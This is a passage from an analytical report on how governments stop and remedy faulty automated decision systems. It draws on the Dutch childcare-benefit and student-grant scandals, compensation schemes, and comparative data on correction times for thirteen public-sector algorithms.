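Agencies often argue that a sudden stop will harm the people who depend on a service. This argument is least convincing when the software only chooses whom to check, because an agency can check fewer people or choose at random for a few weeks. The visa and exam cases show how much a fallback matters. A judge could ask the agency what its fallback is and how long it needs to prepare it, then order a short delay or stop only the harmful part of the system. In Poland's case, a delay of three months might have been enough to remove the restrictions on the third profile, even if the full repeal took longer.

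Withdrawal before judgment is harder to deal with because it suits both sides. The claimants get what they asked for within weeks without risking a loss, and the agency avoids a ruling that other claimants could use. Agencies have the strongest reason to withdraw when they expect to lose, so the cases that reach judgment will tend to be those they have a better chance of winning. Judgments alone may therefore make government systems look more lawful than they are.

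Claimants can reduce this problem by asking for a written agreement before they drop a case. The Home Office had promised to assess the redesigned tool's effects on equality and privacy. An agreement could also have required it to publish those assessments and give the claimants perhaps 30 days' notice before using nationality as a factor again. They could then have returned to court before the new list affected anyone.

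A regulator has more freedom than a claimant, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets it reprimand an organisation for a breach that has already ended. IMY could have used the material it had requested to decide whether the scoring was lawful. This would have taken staff away from work on systems still in use, which is a fair reason to close many cases but a weaker one for a system that an inspectorate had criticised seven years earlier and that had affected parents since 2013.

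## Repairing decisions already made

The Swedish agency stopped scoring parents in 2025, but that alone changed nothing for the parents it had already investigated. Shutting down a system prevents it from making new errors, but the debts, fines and refusals it has already produced stay in force until someone reverses them. People who missed the appeal deadline usually have no right to a new decision, and debt collectors or other agencies may have already acted on the old one.

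### What a repair needs

The agency first needs its log of the old decisions, because the logged data show who was affected and the software version shows which faults were present when each case was decided. Privacy rules usually require agencies to delete personal data after some years, so an agency that discovers a fault should suspend deletion of the affected files immediately.

An agency can then run the old cases through corrected software. Suppose a benefits agency does this for 10,000 decisions. In 9,000 the result stays the same, 600 people had received too little and 300 too much, and the data for the other 100 are missing. The agency can pay the 600 without asking them for anything. It could reasonably let the 300 keep the extra money, because they relied on the agency's mistake. For the last 100, it has to choose who bears the risk of the missing records. Since the agency lost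 them, there is a good case for accepting the person's account.

Recalculating the score is less conclusive when an official also used judgment, because nobody may be able to reconstruct how much the score influenced the decision, as with the Dutch probation service's advice. The agency then needs a general rule for which decisions count as affected. A narrow rule covers only cases in which the corrected score falls into a different category. A broad rule covers every case that an official opened because of the score, which makes sense for fraud detection because those cases would not otherwise have been investigated.

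The agency also has to choose between reviewing each case and reversing all of them at once, as Australia did with debts based on averaged income. It needs a legal basis for paying, either a power to reopen final decisions or a new law, because officials can't give public money to people who owe it under a final decision.

The Dutch government examined parents one by one in the childcare benefits affair, while in the student-grant case it repaid a whole group.

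### Childcare benefit and the all-or-nothing rule

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare fees. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimates of their income and hours, and settles the final amount after the year ends.

For years the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit if a parent could not prove payment of the full fee. For example, a family with fees of €12,000 and a benefit of €10,000 had to pay the remaining €2,000 itself. If it could document only €1,800 of its share, it had to return the entire €10,000, whereas a proportional rule would have reduced the benefit by about €167. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for such cases, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The tax authority also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence,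 and refused them an affordable payment plan.

One of the two main ways parents came under suspicion was through their childminding agency. In 2013, after news reports about a gang that had used Bulgarian residents to claim Dutch benefits, the tax authority set up a team to look for organisations that helped people cheat. When it suspected a childminding agency, it could stop the benefits of all the agency's clients.

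The other way was a risk model that learned from past applications and scored each new one. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why a score was high. From March 2016 to October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

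The model therefore accounts for only part of the harm. It influenced whom officials examined, but the all-or-nothing rule turned small gaps in paperwork into debts of tens of thousands of euros, including for parents the model had never flagged. Switching off the model would not have cancelled any of those debts, and recalculating the old scores would have missed many victims.

### Two warnings in 2017

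In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), about 232 families who had used the same childminding agency. The tax authority had stopped their benefits in 2014 without first examining each family's case, then kept them waiting far too long for decisions on their objections. The Ombudsman recommended an apology and compensation, but the families waited more than two years for any money.

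A lawyer at the tax authority had reached a similar conclusion five months earlier. In a March 2017 memo, Sandra Palmen wrote that the authority had acted wrongly in this case and should compensate the parents. Senior officials did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until late 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary responsible for the compensation scheme.

Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, asked about the affair for years and received incomplete or incorrect answers. Parents who asked for their own files received pages with most of the text blacked out.

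A parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers under oath in November 2020 and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") on 17 December. It found that the tax authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also blamed ministers, the administrative courts, and parliament, which had passed a law with little room for individual circumstances. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, 41 months after the Ombudsman's report and two months before a scheduled election.

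### Compensation for 43,753 parents

In December 2020 the government promised every affected parent at least €30,000. A new recovery agency would first run a quick test to see who qualified for this sum, then assess each parent's file in full. Parents with larger losses could then claim additional damages. In January 2021 the press reported that about 26,000 families were affected. By the deadline at the end of 2023, about 69,500 parents had registered.

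According to figures the state secretary gave the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, in March 2026, the agency had recognised 43,753 parents as victims by the end of 2025 and completed nearly all the full assessments. About 60% of these parents received exactly €30,000, and the average was about €40,400. The whole operation had cost €6.9 billion, including just over €1.7 billion for this basic compensation. The government also pays children and former partners, settles debts, funds support from local councils, and employs the agency's staff, 2,320 full-time equivalents at the start of 2025. It has budgeted €11.3 billion in total, and NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* describes the budget as heading towards €12 billion.

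The assessments were so slow that many parents went to court just to get a decision. Judges ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide within a set period, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines, or 79%. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were open.

Settling additional damages has become the main bottleneck. In January 2025, a committee advised the government to reduce the routes for doing so to two, with one set of standard amounts for both, according to 1848.nl, a site that republishes parliamentary papers. One route is a government portal, which opened last winter (1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026)). The other runs through a foundation, SGH, which helps parents tell their story and calculates their losses. The government once hoped SGH would reach 14,000 settlements a year. In September 2026, SGH was completing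 about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

The official target for completing the financial compensation is still the end of 2027, but Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported in October that the government was expected to miss it. Palmen told members that each year of delay costs about €200 million. A bill sent to parliament that month would also amend the special law behind the scheme to clarify the steps, deadlines and support that local councils must provide (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

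Individual assessment has not been very accurate either. The quick test turned down 14,805 parents whom the agency later recognised after a full assessment, about a third of all the parents it recognised. There may be at least as many mistakes in the other direction. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved and internal emails and memos, reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation without really being victims (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, and the extra cases delayed help for the real victims. The finance ministry is not reclaiming the money.

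If NRC's figure is right, almost half of the recognised parents should not have qualified, and at €30,000 each they received at least €600 million. Nobody has published a re-examination of a random sample of files, which would be the obvious way to test the figure.

### The student-grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. DUO, the agency that pays it, used a risk system from 2012 to find students who were really living at home. The Dutch education ministry described the process in Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024):

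1. Software gave every student with the larger grant risk points for their age, type of education and distance from their parents' home, and sorted them into six risk categories.
2. DUO staff went through the list and chose whom to visit.
3. An outside firm visited the address or questioned the neighbours, and wrote a report.
4. DUO decided whether the student was entitled to the grant. If not, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

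The software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, as the minister told the Tweede Kamer. It also did not use ethnicity. But on 21 June 2023 the news organisations NOS op 3 and Investico reported that 97% of the students whose cases reached court had a migration background, a figure they had gathered from lawyers (Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2023)). Although the figure covered only those students, the minister found it alarming enough to stop the risk system immediately, and DUO switched to visiting a random sample of students.

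The accounting firm PwC and the research organisation Algorithm Audit then studied the old checks. Algorithm Audit found that the software had rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and that staff had then selected them for a home visit six times as often. The researchers found no sign that individual officials had done this deliberately. The working instructions may have contributed, for example by exempting student houses from visits.

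DUO could have discovered part of the problem much earlier. It had checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, and when researchers finally analysed them, they found that age and type of education predicted misuse poorly. Distance from the parents' home was somewhat predictive, but only for certain distances and only among students in higher education. The data protection authority also criticised DUO for never evaluating the algorithm, according to Computable.

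### One decision for ten thousand students

The minister apologised in March 2024, after PwC's report. On 29 October a court ruled in one student's case that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully, because indirect discrimination had affected the selection. Thirteen days later a new minister, Eppo Bruins, announced that DUO would reverse every fine and recovery from the old process since 2012. The reversals affected about 10,000 students. Bruins expected them to cost €47 million, or about €4,700 per student, plus €14 million to carry out.

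Only about 80 students had pending cases in which a court could have ruled on the evidence, and 23 had asked DUO to reopen a closed case. If the government had waited for requests, it might have repaid about 1% of the group at first. Bruins argued that the others would probably win too if they went to court, and that making each of them apply would be slower and more expensive. He did not need a special law, because DUO could withdraw its own decisions.

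| Date | Event | Months since the news reports |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Journalists publish, and DUO stops using the system | 0 |
| March 2024 | The minister apologises for indirect discrimination | 8 |
| November 2024 | The government decides to repay the whole group | 17 |
| September 2025 | DUO makes the first repayments | 27 |
| 2028 | DUO expects to complete the reversals | At least 54 |
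| 2030 | The government aims to complete the payment of damages | At least 78 |

DUO took ten months to get from the decision to the first payment, even though it did not review anyone's guilt. It had to build software and analyse all 10,000 files. Some students were behind on their student debt, others had already won part of an appeal, and DUO had no current address for some. It started with the simplest files (Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026)).

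Repaying the money does not compensate people for the consequences of having lost it. In April 2026 the government therefore added a damages scheme, described in Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026). It will offer €500 each to about 12,000 students who had a home visit but no penalty, and €2,000 each, plus interest, to the 10,000 who had a penalty. DUO will write to all of them, so they don't have to apply. Up to 4,000 others, who were visited during trials between 2009 and 2012, have to come forward themselves because DUO's records of them are too poor.

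### Speed, cost and accuracy

| | Childcare benefits | Student grants |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Parents whom the agency recognises individually | Everyone penalised through the old process |
| People | 43,753 by the end of 2025 | About 10,000 |
| Basic payment | At least €30,000 | The money taken, about €4,700 on average |
| First published finding to first broad offer or repayment | 40 months | 27 months |
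| Expected end | Probably after 2027 | 2028 for repayments, 2030 for damages |
| Total cost | €11.3 billion budgeted | €141 million expected |

The student scheme made its first payments sooner, but its speed advantage is smaller than one might expect. DUO will need about four years to reverse 10,000 decisions, while the childcare agency assessed nearly 70,000 parents in five. The childcare agency had far more staff, but its work was also harder.

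The difference in cost is clearer. Of the €4.3 billion set aside for the childcare scheme from 2026 onwards, about a quarter, or nearly €1.1 billion, is for running costs. The student scheme is expected to cost about €54 million to run over its entire duration, roughly a twentieth as much. But blanket payments also cost money to administer. About half of the €80 million for student damages will go on running costs. That is an average of at least €1,500 for each person who might receive an offer, including the more expensive individual claims, while most of these people will be offered €500 or €2,000.

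The two schemes also treat those individual claims differently. In the childcare scheme €30,000 is a minimum, so a parent who claims additional damages risks little, and nearly 20,000 parents had applied by March 2026. A penalised student who asks for an individual assessment permanently gives up the €2,000 offer and may end up with less. This will keep the queue short but may deter people with large losses and weak paperwork. The government has set aside €4 million for independent legal help, which should reduce that risk. DUO, which made the original decisions, will judge the claims itself, and some students have questioned whether it will be objective. DUO's reason for handling them is that it is more efficient to send the repayment and the offer of damages together.

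Which scheme is more accurate depends on whether the standard is legal or factual. The student scheme repays every student penalised through the unlawful process, so by the legal standard it makes almost no errors among the people it can trace. It does not check the facts of each case, namely whether the student really lived away from home. In the childcare scheme, officials tried to establish who was a victim and apparently made thousands of mistakes, both accepting people who were not victims and rejecting people who were.

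### Paying people who broke the rules

The main objection to blanket repayment is that it rewards cheats. Some of the 10,000 students did live with their parents and claimed the larger grant without being entitled to it. They will now get that money back, along with the fine and an offer of damages, while honest students who never claimed it get nothing. Bruins acknowledged this and called it socially undesirable. The money for the reversals comes from what was left of a reserve for reintroducing the basic student grant.

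In this case there was hardly an alternative. The home visits were the only evidence, the courts would probably exclude it, and DUO can't go back to check where someone lived in 2015. Where evidence does exist, the choice is partly a matter of arithmetic. An individual review saves money only if

share of rule-breakers × average repayment > cost of reviewing one file

With an average repayment of €4,700, a review that costs €2,000 per person is worthwhile only if more than 43% of the group broke the rules. If the payment is €30,000, 7% is enough. This calculation assumes that the review never makes a mistake, and it ignores the harm that a long wait does to innocent people.

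Blanket repayment therefore suits cases where many people are owed small or medium sums, but a large flat sum needs some kind of check. The childcare scheme's minimum payment was high enough to attract weak claims and make wrong approvals expensive, while its individual assessments kept people with strong claims waiting. It might have been better to automatically return to everyone the money the tax authority had taken, and reserve individual assessment for larger losses.

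### Effects that outlast the system

*The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan et al., 2022) examines the 2020 exam grades in Bangladesh, where many pupils take British A-levels. The exam boards dropped the grading algorithm there too, but the study found that this did not undo its effects on the lives of pupils, parents and teachers. The paper calls the effects that remain after a system is withdrawn its "algorithmic imprint".

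In the childcare affair, some parents who fell into debt also lost custody of their children. The government had promised to re-examine the files of all children taken into care, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the government would not do so for now. No formula can recalculate these custody decisions, because debt may have been one of several reasons for them.

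Children may also have claims of their own. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, and a week later members of parliament asked the state secretary about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). The scheme has recognised 122,715 children and pays them an average of about €7,000 each. If the ruling led to €1,000 more per child, the cost would rise by about €123 million.

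The old student-grant system also left DUO with too few reliable records of past checks to validate the new risk model it wants to develop. The old checks mostly cover students whom DUO already suspected, so they have the same weakness as the past investigations that Amsterdam used to train Smart Check. The random checks that began in June 2023 are a better source, though they will provide fewer cases of misuse at first.

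## How long correction has taken: the evidence compared

DUO stopped its student-grant checks as soon as journalists reported the problem in June 2023, after using the risk system for about 11 years. The correction looks fast if measured from the news reports and slow if measured from the system's first use. Judging whether it was typical requires comparing it with other cases. Researchers have no complete list of faulty government systems with the dates when each fault began and ended, so they have collected cases from news reports, court papers and databases of AI incidents.

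### Sixty-one cancelled systems

One such collection, the Data Justice Lab's *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), covers only governments. It identifies 61 systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. Between February and September 2020, the researchers asked experts in these countries for examples and searched media reports, government documents and websites. They then studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people.

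Of the 61 systems, 31 were in use when officials stopped them. Another nine ended after a pilot or test, and three ended during development. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, that came before any known use. These cases have no correction time because the bans prevented faults rather than correcting them.

Most cancellations had more than one cause. The researchers recorded an average of 2.4 per system.

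| Reason for pausing or cancelling | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
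| The company withdrew the product | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Courts played a smaller part than the total of 19 legal action cases suggests, because nine of those were city councils passing bans. The other ten were legal challenges. Eight succeeded, one was still pending, and one led the agency to stop before the hearing.

Critical media coverage preceded 17 of the 31 cancellations of systems in use, and journalists were often the first to tell the public that a system existed. Nearly all the systems that a government body had criticised in a review also received critical coverage, so the counts cannot show what a review achieves without publicity.

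The 12 case studies give start and stop years for 12 systems, because one study covers two systems and another has no dates. The median time from start to stop is four years. This includes development and trials, so it does not measure how long a system was producing errors. It also depends on the start date chosen. Redden and colleagues date Robodebt from its national launch in 2016, although the government had been raising unlawful debts since 2015. They recommend asking how long a system stayed in place after people raised concerns, but their counts do not include this.

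### Forty campaigns to end an algorithm

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied campaigns against algorithms rather than cancellations of them, so they could include campaigns that failed. They searched three incident databases and consulted experts, then selected 40 algorithms from different fields with enough public documents to build a timeline. Of these, 24 had been abandoned in at least one place. The sample includes private products such as chatbots and hiring software.

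They divide the process into six phases, which can overlap or repeat. In discovery, the public learns that the algorithm exists or causes harm. Critics then investigate it (diagnosis) and publicise their concerns (dissemination). The owner responds to the critics (dialogue) and chooses whether to repair or abandon the algorithm (decision). The last phase, death, covers what happens after the algorithm is switched off, including any compensation. Discovery usually means discovery by outsiders, so time measured from that phase can leave out years in which an agency's own staff already had doubts.

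Seven factors affected the outcome or the speed:

- whether people used the algorithm themselves, as with a chatbot, or an organisation used it on them;
- what the owner wanted from it, such as lower spending;
- how many other processes depended on it;
- whether the owner had told the public about it;
- whether outsiders could test it;
- how visible the criticism was;
- whether lawmakers and regulators were willing to act.

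Consumer products ended sooner than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone products were also easier to abandon than software embedded in a bureaucracy. In Arkansas, it took three years and a court ruling to end an algorithm that cut disabled people's hours of home care, and officials then had to quickly build a new assessment process. Oregon's human services department, by contrast, acted soon after press coverage, though it had already spent four years piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment. Senator Ron Wyden contacted the department immediately after an Associated Press story appeared, and the department decided to drop the tool two weeks after the story.

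Johnson and colleagues found that cases ended by a court or executive order took much longer than those in which the owner chose to stop. Owners who are willing to stop rarely need a court order, so courts receive the cases with the most stubborn owners, and the longer times do not prove that litigation itself is slow. The researchers compared timelines by reading them, and with 40 varied cases they could not separate the effect of the court from the effect of the owner's resistance.

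### Larger datasets with few dates

Three studies from 2026 cover many more incidents, though mostly outside government. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used two language models to classify reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, and settled the cases where the models' labels differed. In 972 of 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. In the other 241, the most common reason the system stopped was a decision by a company or other organisation (76), followed by orders from agencies or executives (58) and from courts (41).

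Of the incidents without a stop, 632 could have been stopped if someone had had the necessary technology or legal authority. Perez judged that legal authority was missing in 506 of them. This fits the gap between finding a fault and being able to order a change, but the figure depends on a debatable rule that puts deepfakes and similar content in the legal category. The 80% also includes cases in which the owner withdrew the system after the harm was complete, because Perez did not count this as a stop. The cause of a stop can also be ambiguous. The dataset lists Robodebt as a court-ordered stop because a court set aside one person's debt, although the government had already ended the practice.

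In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) found 91 abandoned systems among 2,109 entries in another incident database. Ethical concerns contributed to the abandonment of 81 of them. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 17 systems that their organisations had abandoned or, in their view, should have. Ethical concerns played a part in only three of those cases, while technical problems played a part in 14 and a lack of resources in nine. The survey is small, but it suggests that public databases miss many of the ordinary reasons for abandoning a system.

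None of these datasets gives correction times, and many of the underlying dates are missing. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, could not find a start date for 865 of 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with US regulators, so they used the date in the database instead. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), such dates usually show when the incident was reported, which may be months after it happened.

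### Thirteen systems compared

Thirteen government systems have enough dates on record for a comparison. "Unknown" means that no date has been established.

| System | Fault starts | First documented warning | Finding reaches a body with authority | Stop | Remediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades, England | 13 August 2020 | July 2020 | July 2020 | 17 August 2020 | August 2020 |
| Child benefit checks, UK | August 2025 | Mid-October 2025 | Mid-October 2025 | End of October 2025 | Nearly complete in July 2026 |
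| Smart Check, Amsterdam | June 2023 | March 2022 | Unknown | September 2023 | Unknown |
| Job-seeker cancellations, Australia | April 2022 | September 2023 | September 2023 | July 2024 | Unknown |
| Nationality indicator, Dutch childcare benefit | March 2016 | Unknown | Unknown | October 2018 | Promised in December 2020, unfinished |
| Welfare model, Rotterdam | 2018 | April 2021 | April 2021 | Later in 2021 | Unknown |
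| Robodebt, Australia | July 2015 | November 2014 | February 2015 | November 2019 | From 2020 |
| Job-centre profiling, Poland | 2014 | Before launch | Spring 2016 at the latest | June 2019 | Existing exclusions stayed in force |
| Visa streaming tool, UK | 2015 | 2017 | 2017 | August 2020 | Unknown |
| SyRI, Netherlands | 2014 | 2018 at the latest | 2018 at the latest | February 2020 | Unknown |
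| OxRec, Netherlands | April 2018 | July 2025 at the latest | July 2025 | February 2026 | None announced |
| Student-grant checks, Netherlands | 2012 | June 2023 | June 2023 | June 2023 | September 2025 to about 2030 |
| Parental-benefit profiling, Sweden | 2013 | 2018 | 2018 | July 2025 | Unknown |

Where only the system's launch date is known, the table uses that date as the assumed start of the fault. The intervals below include only the time when the system was running, so a warning before launch gives a detection delay of zero.

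| System | Before the first warning | From warning to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades | None | 4 days | 4 days |
| Child benefit checks | 2½ months | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| Smart Check | None | 3 months | 3 months |
| Job-seeker cancellations | 17 months | 10 months | 27 months |
| Nationality indicator | Unknown | Unknown | 31 months |
| Rotterdam's welfare model | 2 to 3 years | Less than 9 months | About 3 years |
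| Robodebt | None | 4 years 4 months | 4 years 4 months |
| Job-centre profiling | None | About 5 years | About 5 years |
| Visa streaming tool | About 2 years | About 3 years | About 5 years |
| SyRI | Up to 4 years | About 2 years | About 6 years |
| OxRec | Up to 7 years 3 months | 7 months | 7 years 10 months |
| Student-grant checks | About 11 years | Days | About 11 years |
| Parental-benefit profiling | About 5 years | About 7 years | About 12 years |

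The median total correction time is four years and four months. In the 12 cases with a dated warning, about three-fifths of the combined time passed before that warning, but OxRec, the student-grant checks and the Swedish profiling account for more than two-thirds of this undetected time. Six of the 12 systems spent most of their correction time undetected, and the other six spent most of it still running after a warning.

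In nearly every row, warnings appear to have reached a body with authority quickly, partly because inspectors, lawyers and journalists often took their findings straight to the agency. But staff may have had earlier doubts that went unrecorded. The Robodebt warning is known to have taken three months to reach ministers because a royal commission questioned 115 witnesses, and few other cases have been examined so closely.

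Remediation has the most unknown entries. In most cases where an algorithm had been in use, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that its owner had reconsidered past decisions. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people who had sued, while hundreds of others whose care it had cut received nothing. Even when a government promises compensation, payment may take a long time. *AI Debris* (2026) cites Dutch government reports from 2021 that fewer than half of the recognised victims of the childcare benefits affair had received payments.

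### Cases that never reach the table

The table includes only faults that someone has found. Some systems that started in 2015 may have faults that nobody will discover until the 2030s. The three longest corrections all ended in 2023 or later, so a list of stopped systems compiled in 2022 would have missed them. Redden and colleagues finished collecting cases in 2020, when many automated systems were still new, which limited the length of the corrections they could observe.

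Systems that critics have failed to stop are also missing. Jordan's Takaful programme uses an algorithm to rank households for cash assistance. Critics have complained since its launch in 2019 that it misclassifies poor households, yet it was still in use in 2024, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). Takaful's correction time is therefore at least five years. Leaving out such cases makes correction look faster than it is. If four systems stopped after one, two, three and four years and two others are still running after six, the median for the stopped systems is 2½ years, but the median for all six is 3½.

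Quick, unannounced repairs have the opposite effect. If a programmer corrects a wrong weight the day after noticing it, the agency has no reason to announce it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that no system for recording near misses in AI has been widely adopted. Chappidi and Singh excluded systems that their owners had updated, so their count would also miss successful repairs. Nobody knows whether the missing short corrections outweigh the missing long ones, so the median of about four years should not be taken as an estimate for government systems in general.

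The similar median for the Data Justice Lab's cases provides little independent support, because Robodebt, SyRI, the visa tool and the Polish profiling system are famous enough to appear in both collections. A count of cancellations also cannot show how often governments cancel faulty systems, since that requires a count of all the systems they use. Canada's register, in which Das and colleagues counted 409 systems, could be a starting point if the government keeps the entries for systems it has retired.

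### Why some stops were faster

Visible harm can lead to much faster detection, but it does not necessarily make the agency responsible more willing to stop. Harm was visible in the two fastest cases, the exam grades and the child benefit checks, which may help explain their speed. But Robodebt also sent demands directly to the people it harmed, and it continued for almost three years after critics had publicly questioned its legality.

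The money at stake is a weaker explanation, because the amount saved does not determine how quickly governments correct a system. Robodebt's expected savings gave officials a reason to defend it, but HMRC also expected large savings from its child benefit checks and stopped them within about two weeks. The Department for Work and Pensions has kept its model for advances, although the direct savings are small. Its case is not quite comparable, because the department considers the model's disparities tolerable.

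Several agencies could stop using a faulty system quickly because they had another way to make the decisions. Schools had already submitted their teachers' grades, DUO could visit students at random, and HMRC could restore the payroll check from its pilot. Without such a fallback, an agency may have to choose between making wrong decisions and making none. A fallback did not guarantee a quick stop, however. Dutch probation officers already made a structured assessment before they used OxRec, yet the service took seven months to pause the tool. Robodebt's department could have gone back to asking employers for pay details, though it would have had to check far fewer files.

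Political attention helped speed up correction in Oregon and in the exam case, where ministers faced angry families during a single week of university admissions. It can also make a system harder to stop. Cabinet had approved Robodebt as part of a package of budget savings, so ending it meant giving up money the government had counted on. A minister who has publicly championed a system also has more to lose by admitting a fault than one who inherited it.

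The effect of legal pressure depends on whether a system's owner wants to avoid a judgment or will wait for one. The Home Office gave in about two months after campaigners sued over its visa tool, whereas the Dutch and Polish governments waited much longer for rulings. Access to evidence may also affect the pace. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) reviewed 168 legal cases about algorithms in government and business. Of the 28 cases in which the people challenging a decision had no access to evidence about the system, 17 were still unresolved, compared with 31 of the other 140. A single researcher classified the cases, and the unresolved ones may be newer, but disputes over access could plausibly cause such delays.

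### The same system at two different times

The fast cases often had several advantages at once, and 13 systems are too few to separate their effects statistically. It is better to compare a warning that failed to stop a system with a later event that came just before the same system stopped, because the agency and most features of the system stay the same. San Diego's licence plate readers can also be compared this way, though they are not in the tables because the dispute was mainly about surveillance.

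| System | Earlier warning | Event shortly before the stop | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Public criticism, early 2017 | Solicitor-General's advice and a class action, late 2019 | The department had a new head |
| Visa streaming tool | Inspector's criticism, 2017 | Lawsuit, June 2020 | The pandemic had reduced applications |
| Parental-benefit profiling | Inspectorate's finding, 2018 | Data protection inquiry, June 2025 | Employers now supplied data on absences |
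| San Diego's plate readers | Privacy board's advice, November 2025 | News of alleged police misuse, November 2026 | A council committee had already voted to drop them |

In the first three cases, the later event brought the agency close to a binding legal decision, although critics had raised much the same objections almost three to seven years earlier. The other changes show that legal pressure was not the only cause of correction. San Diego's council voted to stop within days of the news reports, although it faced no comparable legal deadline.
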